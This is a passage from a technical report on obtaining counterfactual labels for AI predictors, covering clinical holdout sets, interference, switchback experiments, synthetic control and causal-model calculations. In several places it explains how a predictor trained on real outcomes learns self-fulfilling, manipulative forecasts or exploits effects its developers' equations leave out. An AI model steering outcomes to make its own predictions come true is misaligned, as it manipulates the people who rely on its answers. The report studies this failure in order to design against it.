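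Another option is to choose the action at random. Suppose there are ten treatments, and doctors pick one at random for each patient in a withheld episode. Only about one patient in ten gets the treatment that the predictor recommended, so 100 withheld answers a year yield about 10 labels. It is more efficient to have the predictor forecast how well each of the ten treatments would work, because every withheld episode then supplies a label for one of these forecasts. In the other episodes, doctors can choose the treatment with the best forecast. The withheld episodes amount to a permanent randomised trial in which most participants don't get the best treatment. Such a trial is possible in medicine because there are many patients and each can get a different treatment, but no government is likely to choose a climate policy at random and keep it for fifty years to train a predictor.

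Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way of scoring advice for their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, whose users do read its answers. In their example, the predictor is asked which research project to fund. The users fund the project it names along with one drawn at random, and reward the predictor according to how much better its project turns out. The label comes from what happens after people follow the advice, so it is not counterfactual. The design's safety comes from restricting the predictor to a short list of answers that its operators believe to be harmless.

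### Patients without a risk score

The closest work on real predictions concerns medical risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome. Doctors try to prevent the outcome in patients with high scores. The patient population and its care change over time, so developers have to refit the score to recent patients. But by then doctors have treated many of these patients because of the old score.

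*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when developers refit a score that has already influenced treatment. Suppose a score correctly identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital, and doctors take their patients off the drug. A new score, fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, will underestimate the drug's danger.

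Repeated refitting can make the scores swing back and forth. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk if untreated, and each percentage point in the score leads to treatment that lowers the risk by two thirds of a point. With a score of 50%, treatment lowers the actual risk to 16.7%, which becomes the next score. Doctors then treat less, and the risk rises to 38.9%. The next scores are 24.1%, 34.0% and so on, approaching 30%. The model used by Liley and colleagues always has exactly one fixed point, where the score equals the risk after treatment. But if treatment responds too strongly to the score, the scores never settle there and end up alternating between two values.

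Even a risk score that settles may be a bad guide to treatment. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, point out that if a score settles at 30% when the untreated risk is 50%, treatment will be milder than the untreated risk justifies. Liley and colleagues construct a case where a better fitting method does not improve measured performance, so a hospital might reject the better score.

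One remedy they propose is a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Their doctors treat them as they would if the score did not exist, and developers fit the next score using only these patients' data. In this report's terms, these patients' outcomes are counterfactual labels. The problem of unread advice does not arise, because the score predicts what happens under ordinary care, which these patients receive.

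Hospitals can't get the same labels from patients who had a score but received no extra treatment, because doctors left those patients untreated for a reason, often a low score. Monitoring the score's accuracy among patients who have one can't replace the labels either. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, where doctors treat the patients at high risk of a heart attack, a rise in the AUC after the model's introduction means that the model did harm if nobody got the treatment before, but good if everybody did.

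### Choosing the size of the holdout set

A small holdout set produces an inaccurate score, and a large one leaves many patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express this trade-off as a total cost,

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where N is the number of patients in the period between two updates and n is the number in the holdout set. The cost k₁ is the average for a patient without a score, for example the chance of the bad outcome. The cost k₂(n) is the average for a patient whose score was fitted to n holdout patients, and it falls as n grows, with diminishing returns.

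A simple case gives an explicit solution. Measure costs relative to a perfect score, and suppose that the remaining cost of an imperfect one is k₂(n) = c/n for some constant c. The total is then k₁n + cN/n − c, which is lowest at

n = √(cN/k₁)

The best size therefore grows only with the square root of the population. The ratio c/k₁ is the number of labels, M, at which a score becomes just as good as no score, so the best size is √(M × N). If M is 100, a population of 10,000 needs a holdout set of 1,000 (10%), and a population of a million needs one of 10,000 (1%).

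By the same formula, withholding achieves less of the possible benefit when there are fewer questions. Suppose again that M is 100. For a year of weekly questions, the best holdout set achieves 81% of the benefit that a perfect predictor would bring. There are only 200 ten-year questions in a decade, so the best holdout set contains 141 of them and achieves less than 9% of the possible benefit, even ignoring the ten-year wait for the outcomes. If N is no larger than M, withholding never produces a net benefit.

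Higher stakes alone do not change the best size. If they make a missing score and an inaccurate one both ten times as harmful, the ratio c/k₁ stays the same, although the total harm is ten times as great.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove results for a world that drifts gradually and unpredictably. If developers update the score at fixed intervals, the best holdout size still grows as √N, but the score goes out of date between updates, and the resulting loss grows in proportion to N. If they instead update more often as the population grows, the total excess loss can grow as slowly as N^(2/3). Without a holdout set, it grows at least in proportion to N, whether developers refit to everybody or never update. Updating more often requires outcomes that arrive quickly, so it is not an option for questions with a ten-year horizon.

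The clinical example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk of pre-eclampsia but carries a slight risk itself, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. With 80,000 pregnancies a year in a population of five million, and the score updated every five years, N is 400,000. The calculation assumes that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk, with or without the score.

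The best holdout set has 12,684 women, about 3% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. Their risk of pre-eclampsia is 2.354%, compared with 2.034% for women with a score, which means about 41 extra cases in the holdout set. The whole population has about 1,240 fewer cases over five years than if nobody had a score. These are estimates from published figures and synthetic data, and no hospital has tested them. Making a holdout set too small can increase harm faster than making it too large, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend in their preprint erring on the large side.

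### Ethical objections

People may object to accepting 41 extra cases of a serious illness. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that the alternatives are worse for the population as a whole, but they admit that this assumes a finite k₁. If leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, the best holdout set is empty and everyone gets a less accurate score.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines the objections in detail. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by uncertainty about which treatment is better. A holdout set mostly lacks this justification. If the score is known to help, the holdout patients are known to be worse off, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. Patients may also expect their doctor to use every available tool, and nobody has told them that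 a score exists and their doctor won't see it.

Chislett and colleagues compare two scores in use. SPARRA estimates the risk of emergency hospital admission within a year for patients in Scotland, and general practitioners use it as one consideration among many. A missing score is unlikely to do immediate or serious harm, so they think a holdout set could be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, where quick treatment can save a life. They consider a holdout set for this model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

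But an inaccurate sepsis score also does more damage than an inaccurate SPARRA score. Chislett and colleagues expect that, in general, inaccurate scores harm patients more in settings where withholding a score would also harm them more. The need for counterfactual labels therefore increases along with the objection to collecting them. The same would be true of a predictor whose answers governments relied on in a crisis.

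Asking for volunteers would partly answer the objection, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the labels would no longer come from a random sample. A compromise is to choose whole hospitals or regions at random. All patients in one place would then get the same care, though care would differ between places, and a few unusual hospitals could distort the sample. Choosing whole hospitals also prevents doctors who see the scores from treating patients who have none. Otherwise, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note, doctors may learn how the score behaves and apply that knowledge to the holdout patients.

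## Answers that affect one another's labels

A predictor in regular use answers thousands of questions, and when the operators withhold one answer, people go on reading the others. Suppose investors ask about the profits of two rival airlines. The operators withhold the forecast for the first airline, but investors read a gloomy forecast for the second and move their money to the first, which buys more planes and earns more. The predictor has then influenced the first airline's profit even though nobody read the forecast for that airline.

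Statisticians call this interference. Number the questions from 1 to N, and let r_j be 1 if people read answer j and 0 if they don't. The outcome of question i may depend on the whole list, so we write it as F_i(r₁, ..., r_N). There is interference if changing r_j for some other question j can change F_i while the rest of the list stays the same. Otherwise, F_i depends only on r_i. The label from the unread world is F_i(0, ..., 0), where people read none of the answers. The scorer instead records F_i with r_i = 0 and nearly all the other entries equal to 1.

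Some users might prefer the recorded outcome, since people will be reading the other answers. But that outcome can depend on what the other answers were, which brings the predictor's own output back into its labels. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes predictors that consider the effects on their other predictions from those that don't. As with later episodes, a predictor that considers these effects could use the forecast people read about one airline to make the other airline's profit easier to predict.

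### An error that more data does not remove

A simple model shows how large the problem can be. Suppose the outcome of a withheld question is

F_i = f_i + b × s_i

where f_i is the outcome if people read no answers at all, s_i is the share of the other answers that they read, and b is the effect of reading all of them. If the operators withhold each answer with probability ε, people read a share 1 − ε of the others on average. The expected label is therefore f_i + b(1 − ε), which is off by b(1 − ε). If b is 2 and ε is 1%, the labels are too high by 1.98.

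Collecting more labels averages out the noise but doesn't remove the error from interference. In the earlier profit example, where labels scatter by 4, averaging 100 of them left a typical error of 0.4. With interference, the typical error is 2.02 with 100 labels and still 1.98 with 10,000.

Developers could try to estimate b and subtract the error, but s_i hardly varies. With 2,500 companies and 1% withholding, the share of forecasts that people read stays within about half a percentage point of 99% in nearly every quarter. Estimating b to within 0.5 from such small differences would take about 16 million labels, or 160,000 years at 100 labels a year.

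Varying the withholding rate on purpose would be faster. At a rate of 50%, the labels would be too high by 1 instead of 1.98, and developers could extend the line through the two results to the point where people read none of the answers. This works only if the effect is proportional to the share of answers read. If investors pass forecasts on to each other, so that half the forecasts move the market as much as all of them, the labels will be the same at both rates, and the developers would wrongly conclude that b is zero.

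### Asking again after a withheld answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking another predictor after an answer is withheld spoils the label. Let E₁ and E₂ be the events that the operators withhold the first and second predictors' answers, respectively. The user wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected outcome when neither answer has influence. But the first predictor's best answer is E(F | E₁), which includes people's reaction to the second answer if the first predictor can anticipate that they will turn to the second.

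The company from the earlier simulation shows the size of the effect. It makes 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if people read one. Suppose users consult a backup predictor whenever the operators withhold the main predictor's forecast, and that each has a 1% chance of having its answer withheld. The backup learns from cases where people read neither forecast, so it correctly answers 6. The main predictor's labels come from cases where people usually read the backup's 6, which raises the profit to 7.8. Its expected label is therefore

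0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 ≈ 7.78

The main predictor, whose forecasts people read 99% of the time, learns to answer 7.78 instead of 6. A second backup would raise its answer to 8.86. If users kept asking until they got an answer, somebody would always read a forecast, and the main predictor's answer would approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast it would reach if no forecasts were withheld.

### Separate predictors with separate draws

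Even if nobody asks twice, several organisations may ask about the same event. A commenter on Wei Dai's post argued that their predictors would learn from one another, because when one organisation withholds its answer, people can still read the others' answers. When asked for an example, the commenter suggested several groups each building a stock market predictor, but did not offer a model of how the predictions would become manipulative.

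The same company can supply one. Suppose two banks forecast its profit and each withholds 1% of its forecasts, using separate random draws. When the first bank withholds its forecast, investors nearly always read the second bank's forecast, o₂. The first bank's expected label is

0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6 × o₂) = 4.218 + 0.594 × o₂

The second bank's labels depend on the first bank's forecast in the same way. If both predictors start by answering 6, their labels average 7.78. Once they have learned to answer 7.78, their labels average 8.84, and the forecasts eventually settle at 10.39. Neither predictor's forecast influences its own label, but both forecasts end up almost as far from 6 as those of a predictor trained on the profits of companies whose forecasts people had read.

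A shared draw solves this, because the banks then withhold their forecasts together and every label is 6. The difference grows with more predictors. If three predictors each have an independent 1% chance of withholding, the chance that all three withhold on the same question is 0.01³, or one in a million. With a shared draw, it is 1%. At 10,000 questions a year, a shared draw would produce about 100 unread outcomes annually, while independent draws would produce about one a century. To reach 1% with independent draws, each operator would have to withhold about 21.5% of its answers.

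### Could competitors share a draw?

Competing developers could share a draw without trusting each other to run it. They would first put their answers in a sealed store. A public random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a national lottery, would then determine which questions' answers to withhold. A shared draw also has an advantage for users. When one bank's forecast is withheld, its rivals' forecasts are too, so it doesn't have to trade against banks that can read theirs.

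The agreement would be hard to enforce. A bank that secretly read its forecast while its rivals had none would have an unusually large advantage, and its trades might be the only evidence. The developers would also have to recognise when differently worded questions concern the same event. Even one popular predictor outside the agreement would influence everybody's labels. A regulator might manage to enforce the agreement among a few supervised banks, but this would be much harder with AI models that anyone can download and run privately.

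Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 shows how hard it is to withhold answers from a whole country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half from an average of 2.4% during the first two business days of the ban. Their total activity did not change significantly, and the effect on releases disappeared in the following days.

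Kreitmeir and Raschky also found more searches for virtual private networks and more use of Tor, two ways of getting around the block. They think the brief fall in releases probably reflects the time people spent restoring their access. Labels from Italy in April 2023 would therefore have come from a country where many people were still reading ChatGPT's answers. *Beyond Code* (2025) studies the same ban with France and Portugal as the comparison group. Programmers there kept their access, and since programmers share code across borders, Italian software could still benefit from answers given to people abroad.

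### Withholding whole clusters

Experimenters have several ways of dealing with interference. One is to randomise whole clusters of people or companies that affect each other, as with the holdout sets made up of whole hospitals. The operators of a predictor would withhold either all its forecasts about an industry or none of them.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much this helps on Airbnb. Their experiment charged some hosts a higher fee. It assigned fees at random to individual listings in a random 25% of the clusters, and to whole clusters in the other 75%. Based on the listings assigned individually, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. Comparing this with the result from whole clusters, Holtz and colleagues attribute at least 19.76% of the estimated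 reduction to interference, which leaves a reduction of at most about 0.277.

The likely reason is that guests who avoid one listing book a similar one nearby. The experiment then counts a lost booking in one group and an extra booking in the other. Hosts copying each other is a less likely explanation, because only 13.3% of them searched for specific dates in their own area over a month. A forecast can likewise affect a company whose managers have never seen it.

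In the model above, suppose that 90% of the effect b comes from forecasts about companies in the same cluster. Withholding the whole cluster reduces the error in its labels from 1.98 to about 0.2, but it also means fewer independent draws. If the 2,500 companies form 50 clusters of 50, the operators can expect to withhold one cluster every two quarters. Each time they get 50 labels, but companies in the same industry tend to have good and bad quarters together. If the correlation between their prediction errors is 0.1, the 50 labels estimate the average error only about as precisely as 8 independent ones would.

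Holtz and colleagues likewise report a substantial loss of statistical power. Many of their theoretical results also apply only to changes that raise demand everywhere or lower it everywhere, whereas a predictor's forecasts would help some companies and hurt others. Above all, the method requires clusters that have little effect on each other. Advice about climate policy can change energy prices and laws in every country, so a cluster would have to include the whole world to contain its effects.

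### Alternating periods and carry-over

If there is only one cluster, the operators can still switch the predictor on and off, so that everybody reads its answers in some periods and nobody does in others. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. Researchers used it in the 1930s to compare diets for dairy cows by feeding each cow different diets in turn.

The SMART trial applied it to intensive care. According to its protocol, *Balanced crystalloids versus saline in the intensive care unit*, five units at one American hospital alternated every month between two types of intravenous fluid, saline and balanced crystalloids. The trial ran from June 2015 to April 2017 and included 15,802 patients, as *Effect of balanced crystalloids versus saline on urinary biomarkers* reports. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* reports that patients had fewer major kidney problems,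 a measure that included death, within 30 days when their unit was using balanced crystalloids.

The trial was less random than its large number of patients makes it seem. The researchers randomised the five units in two groups, for a total of 46 group-months, and because the fluids alternated, the first month's assignment determined all the later ones. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out that switchbacks in general can produce many observations but relatively few independent assignments. Likewise, a predictor that answers 10,000 questions in an unread month provides 10,000 labels from a single month of history.

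Monthly switching suits intensive care because most of last month's patients have left, and the fluids they received cannot affect the new patients. Statisticians call the effect of earlier treatment on later outcomes carry-over. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a ride-hailing company that alternates between two ways of assigning drivers. One method sends the nearest driver, and the other keeps drivers free where the company will soon need them. Just after a switch to the nearest-driver method, drivers are still well placed because of the better method, so the nearest-driver method performs unusually well and the difference between the two looks smaller than it is.

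The same would happen with a predictor. In the first month that nobody read its forecasts, companies would still be carrying out plans based on earlier forecasts, and investors would still remember those forecasts. The label would describe a world where people had read forecasts for years and then missed a month of them.

Hu and Wager assume that the influence of past treatment, called carry-over, fades exponentially. The error in a standard switchback then shrinks no faster than T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, compared with T^(−1/2) without carry-over. At that rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes an experiment a thousand times as long, rather than a hundred times. Discarding the observations from a burn-in period just after each switch brings the rate back almost to T^(−1/2).

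The burn-in has to be longer when the effects of old forecasts fade more slowly. If the old forecasts had an effect of 2 on the outcome when people stopped reading them, the effect after a time k is 2 × exp(−k/τ), where τ is the time it takes to fall to 37% of its original size. With a τ of one month, waiting three months reduces the effect to 0.1. With a τ of ten years, the same reduction takes thirty years, and after three months the effect is still 1.95. Some effects never fade, such as the bankruptcy of a company or the extinction of a species. Hu and Wager's assumption explicitly excludes effects that accumulate or persist.

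People may also react before a switch. Investors who know that the forecasts will return next month may postpone their decisions until then, so the test in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* requires that future assignments have no effect on present outcomes. It also requires the correct duration of carry-over. According to *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024), switchbacks may be unsuitable where carry-over is large, where users or regions interact in complex ways, or where the system changes rapidly. All three conditions apply to the climate question.

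### Building a comparison from other regions

A third design, synthetic control, uses no random draws. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, used it to study Proposition 99, a tobacco control programme that California introduced in 1988. They looked for a weighted average of other American states that matched California before the programme, then used the same weights to estimate what cigarette sales in California would have been without it. By 2000, annual sales per person in California were about 26 packs lower than this estimate.

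Suppose, as a made-up example, that before the programme people bought 110 packs a year in California, 100 in state A and 140 in state B. Weights of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B reproduce California's 110. If sales later fall to 80 in A and 120 in B, the estimate for California without the programme is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 90. If actual sales are 64, the estimated effect is 64 − 90 = −26. The real method matches many years and several characteristics at once.

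This could supply an estimated label even for an answer that people have read. If only one country used a predictor, a weighted average of other countries could estimate what would have happened there without it. But as Abadie and colleagues state, the method assumes that the programme does not affect the untreated regions. If California's programme had also lowered sales by 5 packs in both comparison states, the estimated effect would have been 5 packs too small. The method also requires some regions to be unexposed, or at least exposure to differ markedly between regions. If people everywhere read an answer, there are no unaffected countries to average.

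All three designs therefore fail for an answer that reaches the whole world and has lasting effects. The operators could withhold every answer on Earth for a while, but they would get only one outcome, from a world where people had already been reading other answers for years. They could not repeat the experiment from the same starting point to find out how much of that outcome was due to chance. An estimate would have to come from a model of the world they did not observe.

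### Questions with small or local effects

None of this matters much for questions about rain, and many questions with more useful answers also have only local effects. A patient's risk score may greatly change that patient's treatment, but it rarely affects how another patient's tumour grows. Withholding answers is particularly useful for such questions, because each answer strongly affects the outcome it predicts and hardly affects the others.

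Interference may also leave the useful part of an answer intact. If reading forecasts raises every company's profit by the same 1.98, each label is wrong but the difference between any two labels is right on average, so a predictor can still learn which company will do best. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly recommend asking their low-bandwidth oracle questions where the best answer on the list is the same whether or not the oracle responds.

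But small effects from individual answers can add up to a large one. In the model with 2,500 companies, reading one more forecast changes another company's profit by 0.0008, but together the forecasts make the labels wrong by 1.98. A predictor can also pass every test for interference while few people use it, then develop a large b as more people read its answers.

Developers can check for part of this effect by copying the Airbnb experiment. They would withhold single answers in some clusters and all answers in others, then compare the labels. A difference would reveal effects that stay within a cluster. The comparison would not detect effects that spread evenly across all clusters, because those would shift both sets of labels equally.

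## Computing the unread world from a causal model

If people everywhere have read an answer, synthetic control does not work. Developers then have to calculate the label from a causal model, a set of equations describing how causes and chance produce each variable. If the calculation were reliable, every answer would get a label and operators would not need to withhold any answers.

### Three steps

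The standard method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, describe its three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the background conditions, including the part that was due to chance.
2. Action: change the one variable in question and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the same background conditions.

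A company like the ones in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation makes f = 5 + U if nobody reads the forecast, where U is the quarter's luck and averages zero. If people read the forecast o, the company makes 0.7f + 0.6o. Suppose the predictor forecast 6, people read the forecast, and the company made 9.2.

For the abduction step, we subtract the forecast's contribution of 3.6 from 9.2 and divide the remaining 5.6 by 0.7. This gives f = 8, so U was 3. For the action step, we set the forecast to unread, which Pearl writes as do(unread). For the prediction step, we recompute the profit with U still at 3 and get 8, which is the counterfactual label. The label is higher than the 5 that such a company makes in an average unread quarter because this company would have had the same good luck without the forecast.

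Setting a variable is different from learning its value. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, illustrates this with an old example from philosophy. If we learn that Oswald did not shoot President Kennedy, we conclude that somebody else did, since Kennedy was shot. But if we believe that Oswald acted alone, we conclude that Kennedy would have lived had Oswald not shot him. Likewise, if we learn that nobody read a company's forecast, we might guess that the quarter was dull, whereas setting the forecast to unread, written do(unread), leaves the quarter as it was.

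### When the equations are slightly wrong

The company example assumes that the developers know the two coefficients. Suppose they believe that a forecast adds 50% of its value to the profit, when it really adds 60%. Their computed label is then

(0.7f + 0.6o − 0.5o) / 0.7 = f + o/7

which rises with the predictor's own answer. If f is 6 and the predictor answers 6, the label is 6.86. A predictor that learns from these labels will raise its answer until it settles at 7, where the answer and the label agree. This is much better than the 10.5 it would reach if it learned from the actual profits, but some of the self-fulfilling feedback remains. The developers would not notice it by comparing answers with labels, because at 7 the two match exactly.

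A withheld answer cannot affect its own label, even if nobody understands how the company works. A computed label is independent of the answer only if the equations include every way the answer affected the outcome, with the right strength. A predictor that searches for high scores could therefore benefit from effects that the developers left out. The operators could reduce this risk by still withholding some answers and checking the equations against the labels from those cases.

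### What experiments cannot settle

Even unlimited experiments might not reveal the right equations. Let A be 1 if people read the forecast and 0 if they don't, Y be 1 if the company makes a profit and 0 if it makes a loss, and U be a fair coin flip that gives 0 or 1. In one model, Y = U, so reading the forecast has no effect. In the other, Y = A xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of A and U is 1.

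| | Y = U | Y = A xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a profit if people read the forecast | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a profit if nobody reads it | 50% | 50% |
| Value of U if people read it and the company makes a profit | 1 | 0 |
| What that company would have made if nobody had read it | A profit | A loss |

Under either model, experimenters who withheld forecasts from a million companies would see half of them make a profit. But the models give opposite labels for every company whose forecast people read. According to the general definition in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023), data identify the answer to a causal question if all the models under consideration that match the data give the same answer. These two models match the data but give different answers, so the data don't identify the labels.

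The ambiguity grows with the number of variables. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) considers m separate input-output pairs, each of which can follow either of the two models. This gives 2ᵐ possible worlds, or about a million for 20 pairs, and they all produce the same results in every experiment that sets variables to chosen values. Someone who knew all those results would typically still need about m more yes-or-no facts to know the counterfactuals.

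*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) explains the problem by counting. If the cause and the outcome can each take two values, a case can respond in four ways. A company might profit either way, lose money either way, profit only if people read the forecast, or profit only if they don't. The shares of these four types add up to 100%, which leaves three unknown numbers. An experiment measures only two numbers, the chance of a profit with the forecast and the chance without it.

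Experiments can still narrow the range. Suppose they show that 60% of companies make a profit when people read their forecasts and 50% when nobody does. Then between 10% and 50% of all companies would make a profit either way. For a company that made a profit after people read its forecast, the chance that it would have made one anyway is therefore between 17% and 83%.

Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds*, compute such ranges for larger models, assuming that the equations are known but the probabilities of the background conditions are not. They also warn that published ranges can be wrong. In an example with 700 patients, a formula based only on the causal diagram gives an upper limit of 1.5% for the share who would recover if treated but not otherwise. They construct a model with the same diagram in which the true share is 15%.

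The example is less alarming than it sounds, because its model would be extremely unlikely to produce its data. In the model, 53% of untreated women recover, but in the data only 13 out of 120 (11%) did. Developers should still follow the advice to check that their equations can reproduce the data at all before trusting a range.

Stronger assumptions can produce a single answer. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) shows that the counterfactual outcome can be calculated from the observed one if each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the chance term. The company with a profit of 9.2 meets this condition, since only U = 3 produces that profit. Both coin models also meet it, even though they give opposite labels. The condition ensures that each model gives one answer, but developers still need to know which model is right.

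### Why averages are enough for training

This problem matters less for training than it might seem. The predictor has to answer before anybody knows the quarter's luck, so it cannot be expected to predict the 8 in the first example. Under squared error, its best answer is the average unread profit of companies that look the same in advance, which is 5. If x is what the predictor knows when it answers, its target is

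E[F | x, do(unread)]

and an experiment that withholds answers at random measures exactly this. Reconstructing each company's luck would give individual labels such as 8, 3 and 4, but their average would still be 5.

The two coin models therefore train the same predictor. If people read all the forecasts, the first model gives each company its actual label, and the second model reverses every label. Half the labels are 1 in both cases, so the predictor learns to answer 50%. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes a similar point with a game of guessing a coin toss. In one model, changing the guess always changes the outcome, and in the other it never does. The average effect of the guess is zero in both, so no strategy beats random guessing in either model.

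This argument requires that the causal model get the experimental averages right and that the cases be representative. If people mostly read forecasts for troubled companies, for example, labels from those companies will be too low for other companies unless x includes the signs of trouble.

Individual counterfactuals still matter for other purposes, such as deciding whether a particular forecast bankrupted a particular company. The coin-guessing paper also notes that the choice of causal model affects how much an estimate varies, and so how quickly a system can learn the best decision. But if a predictor needs only the average, developers don't have to solve the hardest part of the identification problem. For the climate question, however, they can't run the experiment that would measure the average either.

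### How hard is the calculation?

Even with the right equations, the calculation may take too long. Running the equations forwards is usually easy. Abduction is harder because it means working backwards from what happened to the conditions that could have caused it, and many combinations of conditions may fit.

*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) gives the example of a small circuit with two gates. One input is on and the other is off. Both outputs are off, although one should be on. An engineer asks whether the circuit would work correctly with both inputs on. Answering this requires working out which gates are likely to be broken, then changing the inputs while keeping those gates broken.

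Han and colleagues assume a fully specified model, with known equations and known probabilities for the background conditions. They use the twin network described earlier, which has one copy of the variables for each world. The running time of standard exact algorithms grows exponentially with a diagram's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables are connected. Han and colleagues prove that if the original diagram has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1, so a counterfactual question takes at most about the square of the time for an ordinary one.

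If the variables are yes-or-no and the treewidth is 10, an ordinary question takes roughly a thousand steps per variable and a counterfactual one takes at most about two million. At a treewidth of 40, the figures are about a trillion and two trillion trillion. Counterfactual questions are therefore manageable whenever ordinary ones are easy enough. A detailed model of the world economy would probably be too densely connected to answer either kind. In tests on random models, the average gap between the two kinds was smaller than the worst case allows.

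The problem is harder when the probabilities of the background conditions are unknown. Zaffalon and colleagues prove that calculating the effect of an intervention on a single variable is then NP-hard, even if the diagram is a polytree, in which at most one path connects any two variables. Computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. The result applies to experimental quantities, so avoiding individual counterfactuals does not remove the difficulty.

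Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues (2024), in *From Probability to Counterfactuals*, start with even less. They take a list of statements about probabilities and ask whether any causal model satisfies all of them. If the statements can add probabilities and use a compact notation for long sums, the problem gets harder at each level:

- For statements about observations, it is complete for a class called NP^PP, which means it is among the hardest problems in that class.
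- For statements about interventions, it is complete for PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.
- For statements about counterfactuals, it is complete for NEXP, where even writing down a solution can take exponentially long.

The ranking depends on which statements are allowed. If statements can also include products of probabilities, all three levels are equally hard, and at least as hard as NEXP. Earlier work showed that without the compact notation for sums, the three levels are again equally hard, but the problems are much easier. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) looks for further restrictions that make such problems manageable.

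All these results concern exact answers in the worst case, but training can use approximate labels. As with interference, more labels average out random errors but not systematic ones. For example, the approximate method of Zaffalon and colleagues always produces a range inside the true one, which can make a counterfactual look more certain than it is, so they also estimate how far the true limits might lie outside their range.

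### Small errors that grow

A fast computer with perfect equations would still need to know the starting conditions. In a chaotic system, small errors in these conditions grow exponentially. Suppose errors double every two days, and the first measurement is wrong by one part in a million. After t days the error is

0.000001 × 2^(t/2)

which reaches 1 after about 40 days, since twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten doublings, or 20 days. To predict a whole year in this way, the first measurement would have to be accurate to about one part in 10⁵⁵.

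Forecasters can correct their errors about the actual world with new measurements every day. Nobody can measure the unread world, so an error made on the first day keeps growing. The two worlds also differ only slightly at first. Reading an answer might make somebody leave the office a minute later, and in a chaotic system that delay could eventually change events unrelated to the answer.

Aalaila and colleagues tested the three steps on simulated systems, including the Lorenz system, three equations known for their chaotic behaviour. They generated a noisy record from known equations and used it to estimate the hidden states, the parameters and the random disturbances. They then calculated what would have happened if one coordinate had started 0.0001 higher, and compared the calculated paths with a reference path from the changed starting point.

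The calculated paths moved away from the reference after about 500 time steps with the true parameters, about 300 with estimated parameters, and about 10 with parameters sampled from the range of plausible values. Throughout, the estimates still fitted the record of what actually happened, so a good fit to the actual world does not guarantee a good counterfactual label. In a simple, non-chaotic model of population growth, the calculated paths stayed much closer to the reference, even though the starting value changed from 10 to 20.

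The experiment probably makes the method look worse than it is, because the reference path leaves out the random disturbances while the calculated paths include them. In a chaotic system, even a perfect reconstruction would eventually diverge from such a reference. But Aalaila and colleagues also gave the method the correct form of the equations, which nobody has for an economy.

One reply to the argument from chaos is that averages can be predictable even when details aren't. For example, one chaotic rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at each step. Two starting values that differ by one millionth typically lead to completely different numbers after about 20 steps, but for almost any starting value, the long-run average is 0.5. Similarly, nobody can predict whether it will rain in a town on a given day ten years from now, but the town's average July rainfall is much easier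 to predict.

Developers can run their model thousands of times from slightly different starting conditions and use the average outcome as the label. They don't need to reconstruct the one true unread world, because the predictor's target is itself an average. The experiment by Aalaila and colleagues compares individual paths, so it is not evidence against averaging.

The reply works best when a system keeps returning to the same range of behaviour, as the weather does. But over fifty years, a small difference might decide a close election, and the winner's climate policy might then last for decades. Developers could still average over many simulated histories, but the result would depend on how often each side wins in the model. They would have only one real history to check that frequency against.

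### People who lack the answer look elsewhere

The action step changes one variable and leaves the other equations alone. This can be wrong when those equations describe people's behaviour, because people adapt to the change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that, for this reason, relationships estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another.

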